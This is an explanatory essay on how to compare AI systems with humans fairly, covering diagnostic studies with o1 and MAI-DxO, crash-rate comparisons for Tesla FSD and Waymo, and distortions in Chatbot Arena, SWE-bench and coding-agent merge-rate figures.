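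The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own its shares. The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while receiving their usual care. Researchers will compare its conclusions with those that doctors reach independently. This would address the objection that the patients were simulated, but it would address the concern about false alarms only if the study includes people who turn out to be well.

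### Real records from an emergency department

Researchers at the same Boston hospital had already tested AI on real patients. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes several experiments with OpenAI's o1 models. *Science* published the study in April 2026 without "superhuman" in the title.

The emergency department experiment used the records of 79 randomly chosen patients as they stood at three moments: on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is (triage); after the first examination by a doctor; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, o1 and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses from the same information. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess, both scorers answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time,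 so the blinding worked. This is a clear improvement on the virtual clinic study by K Health and Cedars-Sinai, whose reviewers could recognise the AI's advice.

| List included the right or a very close diagnosis | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the first examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

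The published version covers 76 patients. On their arrival, the model scored 67.1% and the doctors scored 50.0% to 55.3%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported 67% against 55% "for physicians". Using the better doctor's score was fair, but the 55% is one person's result.

The published figures work out to 51 patients for the model and 42 for the better doctor. Whether chance could explain that difference of nine depends on how often the two disagreed. If only the model was right for 12 patients and only the doctor was right for three, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 20 and 11, it would arise about 15% of the time. In the earlier version, the model's lead over the better doctor was only three patients by the time of admission.

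The cases were selected at random, not picked by an editor for their difficulty, and the model still did better than the doctors. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, took this as the main lesson, saying in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". But each case ran through to admission, so the sample probably left out people who went home without being admitted. It is hard to say whether that helped the model or the doctors.

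The comparison probably favoured the model. Both doctors specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine (Fortune, 2026). They also worked only from the written record, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe before anyone has recorded it.

The main objection is that the researchers scored how often the lists of diagnoses were right, while an emergency doctor's first job is to rule out whatever could kill the patient soon. Naming the most likely disease can wait. Suppose that two of every 100 patients with chest pain have a torn aorta, which can kill within hours. Lists that never include a torn aorta could be right about the other 98 patients and score 98%. A doctor who orders a scan for every doubtful case might save both patients and score no higher.

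Brodeur and colleagues largely concede this. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say that emergency decisions are often about how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what treatment to give immediately. They did measure dangerous diagnoses in a separate experiment with 18 teaching cases. The model's lists included a median of 92% of the conditions that a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than the lists from experienced doctors, trainees or the older GPT-4. With 18 cases, a moderate advantage could easily have gone undetected.

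To show that a model is good at ruling out deadly conditions, researchers would have to count the dangerous conditions that the model and the doctors each missed and the unnecessary scans each ordered. A stronger model would beat o1, which dates from 2024, and might be excellent at ruling out these conditions, but a higher score on the same scale wouldn't show it.

The choice of scoring rule can lead to opposite headlines about the same set of answers. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 29 standard cases to 21 language models, including GPT-5. All the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier on. Fierce Healthcare's headline was *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, but "AI gets nine in ten diagnoses right" would have been just as accurate.

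### AI alone against doctors with AI

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already equals or beats doctors at five mental tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skill.

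Their boldest claim is that once AI is consistently better than doctors, it will also be better than doctors working with AI, because doctors who step in to correct it will do more harm than good. This is plausible, and some arithmetic shows when it holds. Let a be the AI's accuracy, s the share of its right answers that a doctor wrongly overrules, and f the share of its wrong answers that the doctor fixes. Together they achieve

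accuracy = a − a × s + (1 − a) × f

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor overrules 5% of its right answers, the doctor must fix at least 45% of its mistakes to avoid lowering overall accuracy. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same rate of overruling spoils 4.9 answers in every hundred and leaves only two mistakes to fix. A doctor who did no harm with the weaker model would therefore lower accuracy with the stronger one, even by fixing both mistakes.

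Brodeur and colleagues put their results for o1-preview beside scores from earlier studies of the same written cases, which give the argument some support.

| Median score | Doctors with usual references | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnosis cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Five treatment-decision cases | 34% | 41% | 42% | 86% |

Doctors using GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone on either set. But there were only 11 written cases, and o1-preview's lead over the doctors on the six diagnosis cases was not quite statistically significant. In the second row, the newer model scored twice as high as the older one, which shows how quickly a score goes out of date.

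The claim is weaker if AI is better on average but worse on some kinds of case. Medical Economics notes that in a few recent studies doctors did as well as AI or better, including on patients with unusual features. Suppose the AI is right about 95% of typical patients and 60% of unusual ones, doctors are right about 85% and 75%, and one patient in ten is unusual. The AI alone gets 91.5% right and doctors alone get 84%. Sending the unusual patients to doctors and the rest to the AI gets 93% right. This works only if someone can identify the unusual patients beforehand, and the advantage would disappear if the AI became as accurate as doctors on those patients.

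Emanuel and colleagues base their case on a review of articles published since January 2024, so it depends on the cases and comparators that other researchers chose. According to a table of comparisons between doctors and AI published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), most of these comparisons used simulated or neatly structured cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Medical Economics reports that liability, regulation and payment rules also limit tests of AI working alone in real clinics. The evidence therefore leans toward tasks that suit a language model. But it also lags behind the technology, so it tends to understate what current models can do. *Science* published the results for o1-preview 19 months after OpenAI released the model.

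Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company that uses AI in medical care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

The American Medical Association holds the opposite view. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist doctors, and the American College of Physicians says that AI should not replace doctors' decisions. These are positions about who should be in charge, so they are not refuted when AI scores higher on a test. But if AI alone produced healthier patients, keeping doctors in charge would lead to avoidable deaths, and both groups would need evidence that a doctor's involvement makes up for them.

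Robert Wachter, a physician, argues in his book that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he accepts that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases, but objects that Emanuel and colleagues give too little weight to what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and to how much patients will continue to value it. A stronger model wouldn't settle that disagreement. Emanuel and colleagues limit their claim to mental tasks and accept that surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people. According to epocrates, they expect AI to be ready to work alone in some parts of medicine by 2030.

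### When patients describe their own symptoms

"AI alone" is a slightly misleading phrase, because a patient still has to tell the system what is wrong. In a randomized study published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever sources they normally would.

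| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. They often left out important details and did not always accept the model's correct suggestions. The models identified the condition far more often than they identified how urgently to act on it, so their score also depends on which of the two is counted.

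This gap concerns the first of Emanuel and colleagues' five tasks, getting information from patients. In Microsoft's test, a language model with the whole case file answered every question in clinical language. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and don't know which symptom matters.

The Oxford study also has a selection problem. Its participants acted out someone else's illness from a page of text. People who are actually in pain may describe it better, or they may describe it worse because they are frightened or don't have the relevant facts written down for them.

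The three models are now old, and a newer one that asked better questions could close much of the gap. K Health's system, which questions patients itself, did well with real people at Cedars-Sinai. But a developer would have to test a newer model with patients to show that it has closed the gap, because giving it the full scenario would only repeat the test that produced the 94.9%.

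## Crash rates of automated cars and human drivers

Most tests of medical AI use past or simulated patients, but automated cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and their makers publish crash rates alongside figures for human drivers. In these comparisons each mile is a case, and the case mix depends on the type of road, the location and the time of day. The age of the car can also distort a comparison.

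Suppose that human drivers and automated cars both have 2.0 crashes per million miles in cities and 0.5 on highways. People drive 70% of their miles in cities, while one automated system drives only 10% of its miles there.

| | Share of miles in cities | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55 |
| Driving system | 10% | 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65 |

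The system looks 2.4 times as safe, although it drives no better than people on either kind of road.

### Tesla's claim of "10x safer"

Tesla has offered two systems that steer and brake while the driver watches the road. Autopilot, the simpler one, is intended only for highways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. The calculation behind this claim covered both systems, so it compared a large number of highway miles with a national average for all roads.

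Reuters (2026) found a bigger problem in what Tesla counted as a crash. Tesla counted only airbag deployments for its own cars, but for everyone else it used a federal estimate of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former government statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, the ratio fell from ten to about three.

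Tesla argues on its safety page that, of the federal databases it considered, the one covering tow-away crashes is the closest match, because one of the others covers mostly crashes with minor damage and another covers only fatal crashes. But the tow-away data also record which crashes set off airbags, so a closer match was available.

In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the calculation and published separate figures for highways and other roads. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the figures in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. He quotes claims of seven times fewer major collisions overall and five times fewer collisions off highways. On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, compared with a US average of 1.5 million, a ratio of 5.9.

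The overall ratio is higher than the ratio for either type of road. If all three figures count the same kind of crash, the automated cars and the human drivers must have driven different mixes of roads, because with the same mix the overall ratio would lie between 5 and 5.9.

Splitting the figures by road type removes this distortion, but the national benchmark for each type is an estimate. Tesla found no federal data split the same way, so it calculated the ratio of its manually driven cars' crash rate on each type of road to their overall crash rate, then multiplied the national average by that ratio. The estimates are accurate only if manually driven Teslas cover the same mix of roads as other cars.

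In the invented example, suppose that manually driven Teslas do half their miles in cities. Their overall crash rate would be 1.25, so their city rate would be 1.6 times the overall rate and their highway rate 0.4 times. Applying those ratios to the national average of 1.55 gives 2.48 for cities and 0.62 for highways, both 24% too high. The estimates would instead be too low, making Tesla look worse, if owners used FSD for most highway driving and drove themselves mainly in cities.

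### Teslas compared with other Teslas

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to figures that Reuters obtained from S&P Global Mobility. Newer cars of nearly every make have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, which prevent crashes whether a person or software is driving.

Tesla compares FSD with manual driving in its own cars, which it calls the "most direct and statistically valid comparison". This addresses several objections, because the cars are similar and the sensors and definition of a crash are the same. Koopman's objection that some cars are too badly damaged in a crash to send Tesla any data should also apply to manually driven Teslas.

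The comparison also gives Tesla a much smaller advantage. The table shows how the ratio of miles between crashes changes with the comparison.

| What Tesla's figure is compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Autopilot and FSD against all US vehicles, airbag crashes against tow-away crashes | 10 |
| The same, with airbag crashes on both sides | about 3 |
| FSD alone against all US vehicles, all roads, November 2025 | 7 |
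| FSD alone against all US vehicles, highways only | 5.9 |
| FSD against manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, highways only | 1.8 |

Even the 1.8 is probably too high, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Reuters cites research showing that they often avoid such systems in complicated traffic, and Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Manual driving would then include more of the difficult miles even on the same type of road, much as staff are left with the conversations a chatbot passes on. Koopman estimates that cars equipped with FSD had covered only about 2,200 miles each with it switched on, so drivers had plenty of opportunity to choose when to use it.

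The comparison also depends on the rule for assigning crashes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Suppose FSD and manual driving each have ten crashes over 50 million miles under a 30-second rule, and two of the FSD crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after the driver takes over. If Tesla counts those two as manual driving, the totals become eight and twelve, and FSD appears to have a third fewer crashes than manual driving.

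A longer window also counts crashes that may be entirely the driver's fault, such as when a driver switches FSD off and runs a red light 25 seconds later. Publishing the count under both rules would show how much the choice of window changes it.

Under either window, a person is still supervising the car. Suppose the software alone would crash 20 times per million miles and attentive drivers prevent 95% of those crashes. The car and driver together would crash 1.0 times per million miles, which is better than the 1.55 for people in the invented example. Without the driver, the same software would crash about 13 times as often as people do. A good record with supervision is a reason to use FSD with supervision, but it does not show that the car can drive safely without it.

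Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. That seems right, because FSD's advantage shrinks to less than a factor of two when similar cars are compared, and drivers using FSD more on easier miles could produce a difference that large.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways has since risen from 36% to 42% over about a year. On Tesla's benchmark, major collisions are about three times as frequent per mile off highways, so the shift alone would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7%. This explains little of the reported increase in crashes. Airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose by 186% off highways and 160% on them, and by the article's account crashes grew faster than miles.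 Crash rates for each type of road would show whether the driving had become worse.

### What the regulator doesn't collect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving but not how many miles their cars drive. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency to examine Tesla's safety claims, in a letter published by Markey's office (2026). Their statistical objections come largely from Reuters and Koopman, so the letter is not separate evidence that Tesla's claims are wrong.

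The senators' proposals would make companies' public safety claims easier to check by requiring them to report mileage, road type, driving conditions and the method behind each claim. The senators also object that Tesla routinely has the details of its crash reports withheld as confidential business information. NHTSA has described its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare safety records. That purpose is reasonable, but it leaves each company in control of the mileage figures used to calculate its crash rate.

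### How Waymo calculates its human benchmark

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without drivers, so nobody in the car can take over to prevent a crash or switch the system off before a difficult junction. Remote staff can respond when a car requests guidance in an unusual situation, so people still help with some of the hardest cases.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. It describes the method on its safety page.

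Comparing crash rates first requires counting the same kinds of crash for automated cars and human drivers. NHTSA's rules long required companies to report almost any contact, however slight, while people fail to report more than half of all crashes to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag, or caused a serious injury or death. It counts these crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

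Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if its one crash per 100 miles were compared with their one per 200. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for human drivers too.

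The human figures come from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Since dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones, Waymo then weights the human crash rate in each small area by its own miles there:

expected crashes = Σ Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area

This is indirect standardization, the method behind most hospital report cards.

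The last step corrects for injury crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, so dividing the reported number by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%. The correction is uncertain because it uses a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, Waymo's latest figures would still show a reduction in injury crashes of about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

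Waymo's researchers applied this approach to 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Crashes with injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries were all significantly less frequent than in the human benchmark. The difference was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes causing injury (uncertainty range 87 to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types.

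### Driving at two in the morning

The 2025 study matched Waymo's driving to human driving by location but not by time of day. Taxis are busy when bars close, and the share of Waymo's miles driven overnight is four times the share for human drivers. Ignoring time of day therefore makes Waymo's driving conditions look easier than they are.

In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added time of day to the comparison by combining crash records with detailed traffic counts. The study covers 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times that average at weekends, depending on the place and kind of crash. People who drove when and where Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often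 as the general population of drivers.

Against that benchmark, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, the 82% reduction amounts to 359 fewer injury crashes, 189 of which would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

Matching the human benchmark more closely to where and when the cars drive makes Waymo's system look better, whereas a better match makes Tesla's look worse. A crude comparison can therefore understate an AI system's advantage. If the 359 injury crashes Waymo is estimated to have avoided are 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 440 and Waymo had about 80. Without the adjustment for place and hour, the expected number would have been only about 260 to 310, and Waymo would have appeared to avoid roughly 180 to 230 injury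 crashes, about half to two-thirds of the adjusted figure.

Whether to adjust for time of day also depends on which human drivers the automated cars are compared with. Human crash rates rise at night partly because more drivers are drunk or tired. Those drivers belong in the benchmark if the passenger would otherwise have driven home from a bar, but including them makes the benchmark too easy to beat if the passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver.

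Waymo says no public data allow that second comparison across a wide range of crashes. An early attempt, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used ride-hailing records from San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise, a rival that later shut down its service, had significantly more. Waymo had driven only about a million miles under the permit studied, so the result is weak evidence about its current cars. The difference between the two companies does show that one company's good record is a poor guide to another's.

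Car age seems to matter less for Waymo than for Tesla. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

### The latest totals

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Its safety page reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (841 fewer), 82% fewer airbag crashes (357 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death (55 fewer). These figures are adjusted for location but not for time of day.

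Adjusting for the hour would not necessarily raise the 82% further. The expected injury rate in the time-of-day study works out at about 3.4 crashes per million miles, lower than the 3.77 on the safety page. The two calculations differ in period, cities and method, so readers can't simply add one adjustment to the other.

The reduction also varies a lot between cities.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
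|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate is similar in every city, and most of the variation in the reduction comes from the human benchmark. The 82% reduction is an average over Waymo's current mix of cities, so it would shrink if the company moved cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles, even if no car drove differently. The figures also don't show how the cars would perform in heavy snow, because none of these cities gets much of it.

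The serious-injury result is based on only about three crashes, where 58 were expected. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough to produce a statistically reliable result for deaths alone. In preparation, its researchers calculated the fatal crash rates of human drivers in the 50 largest US urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. Compared with the national average, a system exactly as safe as local drivers would look about three times safer in Boston and about three times more dangerous in Memphis.

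### Who checks the figures

Waymo employees wrote most of these studies. The main ones passed peer review, and the crash reports and the data behind the safety page are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. But they cannot check the mileage, which only Waymo measures. If its cars crashed as often as human drivers, Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction.

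The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. To address the reporting problem, the researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that test, even with doubtful cases included. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

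The judgements were subjective, and the companies had written the descriptions. But the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 crashes to produce the whole difference.

The institute's results by city are less uniform. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where Waymo drove few miles. The San Francisco figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 90% because the institute included milder crashes, and Waymo's advantage is smaller in some of those. For example, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The institute also used human crash rates for the whole urban area and all hours, which probably understates the risk on the streets where Waymo drives most.

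*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that automated cars and human drivers have, without using mileage. If automated cars reduce intersection crashes by more than crashes in general, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. The study's results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The comparison cannot show whether automated cars crash less often overall, because a car that had every type of crash twice as often would have the same mix.

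Researchers have collected the rules for such comparisons in the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which include matching crash definitions and mileage, and accounting for geography, road type and the conditions in which a system operates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) stresses that dividing crashes by miles is not enough by itself, because the comparison still depends on how researchers build the benchmark.

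The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which Tesla uses. Going from 750,000 to a million miles per crash looks like the same improvement as going from 250,000 to 500,000, because both add 250,000 miles, but the first prevents a quarter of crashes and the second prevents half.

John Scanlon, the checklist's lead author, works for Waymo, and Waymo's researchers assessed their own 2025 study against the checklist. The study's compliance therefore doesn't amount to an independent audit. This is no reason to reject the rules, which the institute's researchers also cite.

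### Harm without a collision

A car can endanger people without hitting anything. The senators' letter cites a news report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns against car dependence, adds that Waymo cars have passed school buses and parked in bicycle lanes. If a driverless car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in any crash rate.

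The senators want companies to report blocked emergency vehicles, sudden stops, traffic violations and incidents with school buses, which the federal crash reports do not cover. These incidents would have to have seriously harmed dozens of people to offset the 55 serious crashes that Waymo's cars appear to have avoided. That seems unlikely, but researchers can't check this without records of them. They would also need the same records for human drivers, who also block ambulances and pass school buses.

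Empty driving also complicates the comparison, because empty miles increase the denominator but carry no passenger who could be hurt. Streetsblog USA cites a finding that Waymo cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Waymo replies that airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. The possible distortion is also limited, because even if half of all Waymo miles were empty, the company would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with passengers, still 64% below the benchmark. Crash rates do not measure the harm that the extra traffic does to cities.

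## Leaderboards, benchmark subsets and merged code

Developers of language models and coding agents have more control over what the public sees than carmakers, who cannot easily hide a serious crash because the police usually record it. They can test dozens of versions of a model and publish only the best score, or leave tasks out of a test. People who use coding agents can also throw away bad work before anyone else sees it, which improves the agent's public record.

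### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

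Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

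Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will usually be too high, because every score contains some luck. Suppose each version gets n votes against opponents of equal strength. Its share of wins then has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one point on the scale is worth about 0.00144 of that share, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n points. The best of N equally good versions will on average exceed their true level by

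excess = e_N × 347 / √n

where e_N is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tested | e_N | Excess with 1,200 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the real leaderboard twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

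Arena's operators point out in their published reply that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of random variation.

The operators have a stronger case about the size of the effect. The summary of findings by Singh and colleagues gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, although elsewhere they give about 50 points from 20. Arena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The rough calculation above gives 14, so luck alone probably adds 10 or 20 points rather than 100, but that is still enough to pass several models.

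Arena also argues that letting developers find their best version is good, and this is partly right. Suppose the true strengths of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds the same amount of variation. The highest scorer would be about 28 points above the average version. About half of that lead would reflect real strength, and users would benefit from it if the company released the same version. Singh and colleagues say there was no guarantee that the company would do so.

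Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. They also disagree about access to private testing, which Singh and colleagues describe as an unstated privilege of a few companies. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as it has capacity for, and that Arena tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

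Arena announced that it would label retired models and state explicitly that everyone may test several versions. If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, the published score will be provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes after release. Arena did not announce the changes Singh and colleagues most wanted, which were to publish every private score and limit how many versions a company can test at a time.

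New votes reduce the excess, but slowly if the old votes still count. A version with 2,000 votes before release and 2,000 afterwards would keep about half of the lead it gained by luck. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove that lead at once. The threshold of ten is also lenient, since the best of ten versions gains about three-quarters as much from luck as the best of 27.

Private testing may also benefit the developer, because each version collects visitors' requests that the developer can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests judged by an AI, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

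### Leaving out part of a test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real problem reports in software projects. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a success rate of 54.6% on 477 of the tasks, leaving out 23 that would not run on its systems. OpenAI disclosed the omission and said that counting the 23 as failures would lower the rate to 52.1%. Counting them as successes would have raised it to 56.7%.

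An omission of this size can change which model appears to be ahead. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on the same 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. That means GPT-5 solved about 357 tasks and Claude about 372. On the full set, GPT-5's rate could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%. To match Claude, it would have had to solve about 15 of the missing 23, or two-thirds. This is quite plausible, since it solved three-quarters of the others, but the published figures could not show which model was better.

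OpenAI left out the same tasks each time for a technical reason, so there is little sign that it did so to improve its score. Letting a company withdraw after a test has begun is more worrying. The Vals Legal AI Report, published in February 2025 by the testing company Vals AI, compared legal AI products with lawyers on seven kinds of task. Vendors chose which tasks to enter, much as American medical practices choose which quality measures to report. Harvey, a legal AI company, entered six and had the best score among the AI products on five. LexisNexis withdrew its product before publication.

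A vendor may withdraw a product because it would rather have a newer version tested, so a withdrawal does not prove that the product did badly. But the option to withdraw can distort industry-wide results. Suppose many products have the same true score of 75, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points. If every vendor with a result below 75 withdraws, the remaining products will average 79. A reader who compares that average with the lawyers' score will overestimate AI by four points.

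### Merge rates and private drafts

Coding agents do much of their work on public projects, where anyone can calculate the share of their pull requests that maintainers accept. Trackers disagree on the denominator for this share, called the merge rate, although it seems harder to manipulate than a test score because people who need working code decide the outcome. LogicStar, a company that runs one tracker, divides merged requests by closed ones, leaving out those still open, while other trackers count every request.

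Merge rates vary by agent and by type of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that Yu and colleagues also studied, and found merge rates of 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 84.0% of agents' routine maintenance but only 55.4% of their attempts to make code run faster.

However, different mixes of task types cannot explain Codex's lead over Copilot, because Codex's rate on its worst type of task (68%) was higher than Copilot's on its best (63%).

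A better explanation is that the agents' pull requests become public at different stages. According to LogicStar, Copilot opens a draft pull request before anyone has approved the work, while Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves it. The next table shows how this could affect two equally good agents that each write 100 changes, 45 of them good enough to merge.

| | Drafts in public | Drafts in private |
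|---|---|---|
| Changes written | 100 | 100 |
| Bad changes that the user discards before opening a request | 0 | 45 |
| Pull requests opened | 100 | 55 |
| Pull requests merged | 45 | 45 |
| Merge rate | 45% | 82% |

Private drafting is reasonable because it spares maintainers from reading bad code. But the user filters the agent's changes before submitting them, so nobody outside knows how many the agent wrote. This is like letting an AI system abstain from questions without reporting what share it answered.

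The programmer Simon Willison describes a tracker, PRarena, that plots success rates for all pull requests and for those marked as ready for review. The second rate corrects for public drafts, but not for work that users discarded before opening a pull request. A fair comparison would have to start from the tasks users gave each agent.

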